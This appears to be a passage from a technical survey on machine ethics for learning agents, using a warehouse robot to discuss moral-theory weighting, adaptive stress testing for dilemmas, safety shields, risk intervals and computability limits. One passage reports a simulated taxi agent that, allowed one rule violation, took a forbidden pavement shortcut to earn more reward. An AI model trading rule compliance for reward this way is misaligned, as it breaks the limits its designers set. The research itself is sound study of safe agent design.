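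Weighing the theories works best when the designers are unsure which one is correct and don't want the robot to act as if they were certain. The 2020 paper also shows how to train the agent for many credences at once, so the designers can change the credences later without retraining it. But the credences are themselves a moral judgment, and nobody can measure them the way the robot measures slides. Dennis and Fisher object that optimising several objectives at once makes a system harder to explain and verify.

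There is little experimental evidence for choosing between the two approaches. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed the research up to the beginning of 2024. They found that teams rarely used the same test settings and generally compared their ethical agents with agents that had no ethical component.

Rescaling can also make the robot's choice depend on an action that neither theory ranks best. In the example, waiting is never the best option under either theory, but if the designer deletes "wait" from the list of actions, the threshold drops from 65 to 50 percent. With a credence of 60 percent in the harm theory, the robot then takes the ramp instead of the corridor. The paper's version averages the spread over many situations, which should weaken this effect.

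## Checking a learning agent for dilemmas during operation

The robot can choose an action in a dilemma by ranking the rules or weighing the theories, but any action it chooses still breaks a rule. In *Using Adaptive Stress Testing to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas*, Reuel, Koren and colleagues (2022) therefore propose keeping agents out of dilemmas. As in the earlier rule-based test, a state is a dilemma if every available action breaks at least one rule. They treat a dilemma as a failure, like a collision, and search in a simulator for the most likely ways an agent could get into one.

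### Searching for the likeliest path

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the search method and its use on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The researchers looked for near mid-air collisions in simulated encounters of two or three planes. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

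In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns how the robot should act. In adaptive stress testing, the robot's policy stays fixed, and the program learns which events in the surroundings would make it fail. It chooses the disturbances, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or people's movements. If $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$, the program looks for the sequence with the highest value of

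$$\prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t)$$

among those that end in a failure. The probabilities keep the search from returning absurd accidents. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane at the last moment.

At each step, the program receives a reward of $\log p(x_t\mid s_t)$, which is zero for an event with probability 1 and more negative for less likely events. The program also receives a large penalty if a run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable path that ends in a failure has the highest total reward.

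Suppose the warehouse floor is wet on 30 percent of trips and someone is in the work area on half of them. The ramp causes a slide 10 percent of the time when wet and 2 percent when dry, and a slide towards an occupied work area leads to a dilemma. With a penalty of 1,000, three of the possible paths score as follows:

| Path | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wet floor, area occupied, slide | 1.5% | −4.2 |
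| Dry floor, area occupied, slide | 0.7% | −5.0 |
| Dry floor, area occupied, no slide | 34.3% | −1,001.1 |

The search would return the first path, and the designer could respond by closing the ramp on wet days.

With so few events, a program could list every path. An aircraft simulator has too many paths to list, so Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly extends the most promising sequences found so far and sometimes tries others. If the search can't access the simulator's internal state, it can choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly.

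Recognising a dilemma takes more work than recognising a collision. The program can tell from two planes' positions whether they came too close, but to recognise a dilemma it has to check that every available action breaks a rule. If the rules concern outcomes, it has to simulate each action from each state that the search reaches.

### Limits of the search

In *Using AST to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas*, the slides that accompany their proposal, Reuel and colleagues sketch a toy simulator and list three problems. The first is the availability of simulators for ethical decisions. For example, a warehouse simulator may model friction but not whether anybody needs the emergency exit. Second, the method needs well-defined rules for each context. Their own example, "don't harm humans", doesn't specify whether a bruise counts as harm. Third, the current setup ignores the later effects of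 an immediate decision. If the robot blocks an exit for a minute, the search counts one broken rule, whether or not a fire breaks out during that minute.

Stress testing also has limits that apply to any kind of failure. According to Koren and colleagues, it requires accurate models of everyone involved and may settle on a path that is only locally optimal. Lee and colleagues note that searches for failures generally can't prove that none exist.

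*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) adds that the failures the method finds are usually small variations on one path, and that the method gives no valid probability of failure. In the table, the most likely path has a probability of 1.5 percent, but the total probability of a dilemma is 2.2 percent. The difference can be much larger, since a thousand distinct paths with a probability of 0.01 percent each add up to 10 percent.

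Lipkis and Agogino propose to estimate the total probability of a dilemma by running more simulations around the paths already found. Suppose a dilemma occurs only after an event with a probability of 0.001. In 1,000 ordinary simulations, the event has a 37 percent chance of never happening. The program can instead make it happen in half of the runs and count each resulting dilemma as $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$ of one. If 500 runs end in a dilemma, the estimate is $500 \times 0.002/1{,}000 = 0.001$, which is correct. Lipkis and Agogino tested the method on a simulated aircraft landing in gusty wind. They warn that the estimate tends to be too low, because the extra simulations may cover only some of the failures.

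### Testing what a system does in a dilemma

Other researchers look for dilemmas to judge the system's choice. In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues propose searching for scenarios that force a choice between actions of similar ethical status. In their example, a self-driving car loses 1 point for not giving way to an ambulance, 0.5 for damaging another car and 2 for hitting a person. The car fails the test if it blocks the ambulance to avoid damaging another car, but passes if it does so to avoid killing a pedestrian. The researchers consider it one of the main difficulties to decide which answers are acceptable, and want the people affected to correct the program's verdicts.

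In *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Tang, Zhou and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by comparing scenarios that differ in one respect, such as a pedestrian's age. A fair system should behave identically in both, whatever the right behaviour is. They also test a few priorities they consider widely accepted, such as protecting people before animals. In a simulator, they started a car at 100 km/h so that it could not avoid a collision. In one scenario, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar. This suggests that the driving system gave people no priority over animals, but doesn't show whether it recognised a dilemma. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects more generally that researchers misuse philosophical thought experiments when they use them to validate machines.

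### From the simulator to the running robot

Developers run all these tests in a hand-written simulator before the system enters service. A learned world model could replace the simulator, and the agent could then check for dilemmas at every decision. No published system seems to do this, though one may exist in a neighbouring field.

The closest method to checking a learning agent for dilemmas during operation is probably one by Makarova and Abbas that Alcaraz describes. The agent learns the transition probabilities, and a program expands the resulting model into a tree of possible futures. The program marks the states that break a norm and passes this information back along transitions whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold. It then calculates a policy that completes the task without entering a marked state. But the method assumes that the norms never conflict, so it excludes dilemmas.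 Alcaraz also considers it unrealistic for large environments, because the program has to store what follows every action in every state.

A search for rare events in a learned model relies on the parts of the model that were learned from the least data. If the model contains a path to a dilemma when no such path exists in reality, the robot is more cautious than necessary. If the model is missing a real path, the search can't find it, and the robot won't discover the dilemma until it happens.

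Once the program has marked the dilemma states, it can calculate the probability of reaching one within $n$ steps the same way a monitor calculates the risk of a violation.

### An action that nobody has tried

This example is hypothetical and untested. An emergency exit lies at the foot of the ramp, next to the work area. If the robot slides while someone is in the area, it can only roll on into the area or stop in front of the exit, and the site's rules forbid both. In an interval model, the probability of ending in this dilemma is 1 to 8 percent if the robot takes the ramp and at most 0.5 percent if it takes the corridor. The designer allows at most 5 percent.

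The corridor passes because its upper bound is below the limit. The ramp is inconclusive because the limit lies inside its interval. The robot therefore takes the corridor.

Now suppose that the robot could also reverse after a slide, which it has never tried. It might climb back up the ramp, or its wheels might spin while it continues into the work area. Let $\ell_a$ and $u_a$ be the lower and upper bounds on the probability that action $a$ breaks a rule, and let $\Delta$ be the highest permitted probability. A program can then distinguish three cases:

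- The state is a dilemma if $\ell_a > \Delta$ for every action.
- It is not a dilemma if $u_a \le \Delta$ for at least one action.
- Otherwise, the available knowledge doesn't settle the question.

Rolling on and stopping are both certain to break a rule. For reversing, the bounds are 0 and 1, so with $\Delta = 0.05$ the third case applies. A pessimistic check uses the upper bound and reports a dilemma, while an optimistic check uses the lower bound and reports none. Determining which is right requires information about what happens when the robot reverses, which more computing power would not provide.

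The uncertainty also affects the choice of route. If reversing works, the state at the foot of the ramp is not a dilemma, and the ramp's risk of leading to one is zero. If it doesn't, the risk is 1 to 8 percent. Until this is known, the correct interval for the ramp is 0 to 8 percent. With a stricter limit of 0.5 percent, a pessimistic check would reject the ramp, although it might be harmless.

Someone could test this by letting the robot slide and reverse when the building is empty. 59 successes in a row would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 5 percent. The test slides would need the same speed, load and floor as those in normal operation. An engineer might also calculate the answer from the motor's power and the tyres' grip.

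If the robot slides before anyone has tested reversing, caution alone doesn't determine what it should do. If the worst outcome of reversing is that the robot continues into the area, then reversing is no worse than deliberately rolling on, and it might break no rule. Reversing could still be worse than stopping in front of the exit.

### An empty list of permitted actions

A shield like the one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* gives the agent a list of permitted actions, and in a dilemma this list can be empty. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), the shielded policy sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. If every action is unsafe, the sum is zero and the division is undefined. A default policy then takes over, but it can only pick actions that the shield classifies as unsafe.

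*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses the relative limit described earlier, which compares each action with the safest one available. This always leaves at least one action, but the program no longer detects dilemmas. If rolling on and stopping are both certain to break a rule, they are equally risky, so the shield permits both and raises no alarm. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses fixed limits on risk, such as 0.01 or 0.001, which can reject every action. A designer could combine the two, using a fixed limit to detect a dilemma and a relative one to choose an action.

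But an empty list does not prove there is a dilemma. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* notes that errors in a shield can cause it to discard safe actions. Suppose three actions are safe and the shield wrongly rejects each of them 10 percent of the time, independently. It will reject all three in one of every 1,000 decisions on average, so a robot that makes ten decisions a second would face about 36 false dilemmas an hour. The program should therefore record which rule removed each action, and whether the reason was a known outcome or a wide interval.

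Training an agent to choose only from a list of legal actions can make its choice worse in a real dilemma, where every action is illegal. Alcaraz points out that such an agent has not learned how many violations the illegal actions lead to.

### Gaps in the rules and in the horizon

A check can also report a permitted action where there is none. Suppose the robot can reverse out of the dilemma, but would knock over a rack of solvent by doing so. If no rule mentions the rack, the program classifies reversing as permitted.

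Writing more general rules helps only to a point. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, discusses the rule "never kill a human". A designer can never finish listing the ways of killing someone, and forbidding the robot to *cause* a death requires a definition of "cause", which is just as difficult. Very broad rules forbid too much. If the robot must not damage anything, every trip is a violation because it wears the tyres.

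A short horizon causes similar errors. Alcaraz notes that a supervisor considering only the present action can permit a legal step that makes a later violation unavoidable, and that a small violation now is sometimes better than a worse one later. For example, pallets might block the far end of the corridor, and a cart behind the robot might then trap it in front of a fire door at its eighth step. A check that looks only three steps ahead would report no risk at the start.

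A longer horizon would reveal the risk, but it would also allow more error to accumulate. By the simulation lemma, a one-step error of 0.002 can shift the predicted probability by 0.006 over three steps and by 0.05, the entire permitted risk, over 25 steps.

If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the program doesn't need a fixed horizon. It treats dilemmas as forbidden states and works backwards, as in the braking example, removing every state from which no action is sure to avoid them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes a shield that keeps agents with incomplete observations out of such states. Like a classical shield, however, this backward method would never permit the ramp.

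### Breaking a rule to learn about it

The robot can narrow the ramp's interval of 1 to 8 percent only with more crossings. If the true probability of a dilemma is 3 percent, the robot needs slightly more than 500 crossings to bring the upper end of the 95 percent Wilson interval with continuity correction below 5 percent. About 15 of those crossings would end in the dilemma, and the robot would break a rule each time.

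A precautionary rule can make this worse. Suppose the site forbids every action whose effect on people is unknown. A new robot has no data on the effects of any action, even waiting, which could block someone's way. Every action is therefore forbidden, and the robot is in a dilemma from the start. The rule also prevents it from collecting the data that would end the dilemma. The designer has to provide some actions already found to be safe, or an exception for supervised tests.

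### Breaking the least, stopping, asking or staying away

If every action breaks a rule, the program can choose the one that does the least damage. Alcaraz describes a learner developed by Neufeld that estimates the future reward and the number of future violations for each action. Among the actions with the fewest expected violations, it picks the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose stopping in front of the exit breaks one rule immediately and leads to 0.3 further violations on average, while rolling on breaks one rule immediately and leads to 0.1. The learner would roll into the occupied work area, because it expects 1.1 violations from rolling on and 1.3 from stopping. Most people would probably prefer a blocked exit, so counting violations is not enough to choose the least damaging action.

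Allowing a few violations can also change what the agent does when there is no dilemma. Alcaraz tested this with a simulated taxi that was allowed one violation. It took a forbidden shortcut over a pavement and earned more reward, while a version that was allowed none obeyed the rule.

Least-violation methods may also give the agent no reason to avoid dilemmas. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* acknowledges this problem in its own method, which treats the chosen action as fully compliant when one norm overrides another. The paper suggests a smaller penalty for the overridden norm. With a penalty of 1 for each dilemma, the agent would lose 0.01 to 0.08 points per trip on the ramp and at most 0.005 in the corridor, so it would have a reason to prefer the corridor.

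The program has to check stopping like any other action, because stopping can also break a rule. The robot at the foot of the ramp breaks one by stopping, and would not face a dilemma otherwise. Stopping is more useful when the robot doesn't know whether it faces a dilemma, provided that a delay does little harm.

A person can help by providing information, such as that the work area is now empty, or by creating a new option, for example by moving everyone out of the way. They can also make the decision and take responsibility for it. But a robot has no time to ask once it is sliding, so it would have to ask at the top of the ramp. As long as the check is inconclusive, the robot would ask on every trip, and the supervisor might start approving its requests without looking.

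The last option is to avoid the dilemma earlier, as Reuel and colleagues propose. In the example, the agent loses 3.5 points per trip by taking the corridor if the slide probability is 5 percent. Some shields already keep the agent at a distance from danger. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent in a grid world must stay a minimum distance from lava, and this distance depends on the permitted risk.

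An agent can avoid a dilemma only if it can predict the dilemma and has another route. The robot in the storeroom cannot avoid the dilemma that begins when a worker gets hurt. Even with a 0.5 percent chance of a dilemma per trip, taking the corridor would lead to about five dilemmas in 1,000 trips, so the robot also needs a way to respond when one occurs.

The agent also needs rules for what to do after a violation. The safety automaton described earlier stays in its violated state forever, so it cannot distinguish a robot that clears the exit immediately from one that stays there all day. A contrary-to-duty obligation, such as "if you have blocked the exit, move away and report it", can make this distinction. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check such obligations from the states that follow a violation. In one test, an agent had a duty to reach a checkpoint. They forced it to move north first, then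 verified its obligations from the state it reached.

### What no program can decide

Jilk argues that no general procedure can decide in advance, for every agent, whether it will always behave well. An agent here is any program that chooses its next action from the history of its actions and observations. It behaves well if it always continues a good history with a good action. The proof uses Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute.

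The theorem applies only if the rules are "viable", meaning that good behaviour is always possible. That would exclude dilemmas, but Jilk's formal condition is too weak to guarantee it. The condition requires a good action for each possible next observation, but the agent has to act before it makes that observation. Suppose the robot must go left or right without knowing which side is occupied. In each case one of the two actions is good, so the rules count as viable, but neither action is good in both cases. The proof needs an action that is good whatever happens next. The proof works if the verdict on an action does not depend on what follows, a property that Jilk defines but does not require.

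The theorem concerns arbitrary programs without a limit on memory or running time. It does not rule out checking one robot with a finite model, a fixed policy and a limited horizon, because a program can examine every case. Jilk also accepts that people can prove properties of particular agents, and proposes a "deontological governor", essentially a shield, which lets an action through only if it conforms to the rules. The governor should be fairly easy to build if the rules are computable, and it does not have to change when the agent learns. Jilk sees a more serious difficulty with rules about outcomes, because they require a complete model of the world, which nobody has.

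*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how long ethical calculations take. In an introductory example, a customer at a salad bar rates each ingredient separately, so 1,000 ingredients take 1,000 steps. If the taste depends on the combination, 30 ingredients allow more than a billion salads, and considering them all at one per second would take 34 years. Stenseke finds that most problems posed by the main ethical theories become intractable in a similar way, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, so designers have to accept a less than optimal answer to get one in time.

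These results describe how the amount of computation grows in the worst case, so a small problem may still be easy. A dilemma check also requires less than finding the best action, because one permitted action is enough to rule out a dilemma. With five actions and 20 rules that can each be checked against one action at a time, the program needs at most 100 tests.

Looking ahead takes more computation. With four actions and a horizon of 20 steps, there are about a trillion possible action sequences. If the robot can observe its state and there are 10,000 states, the program can work backwards from the last step and evaluate only $20 \times 10{,}000 \times 4 = 800{,}000$ combinations of step, state and action. But the number of states grows quickly as the rules become more detailed. Adding 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the exit is clear or someone is hurt, can turn 10,000 states into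 more than ten billion.
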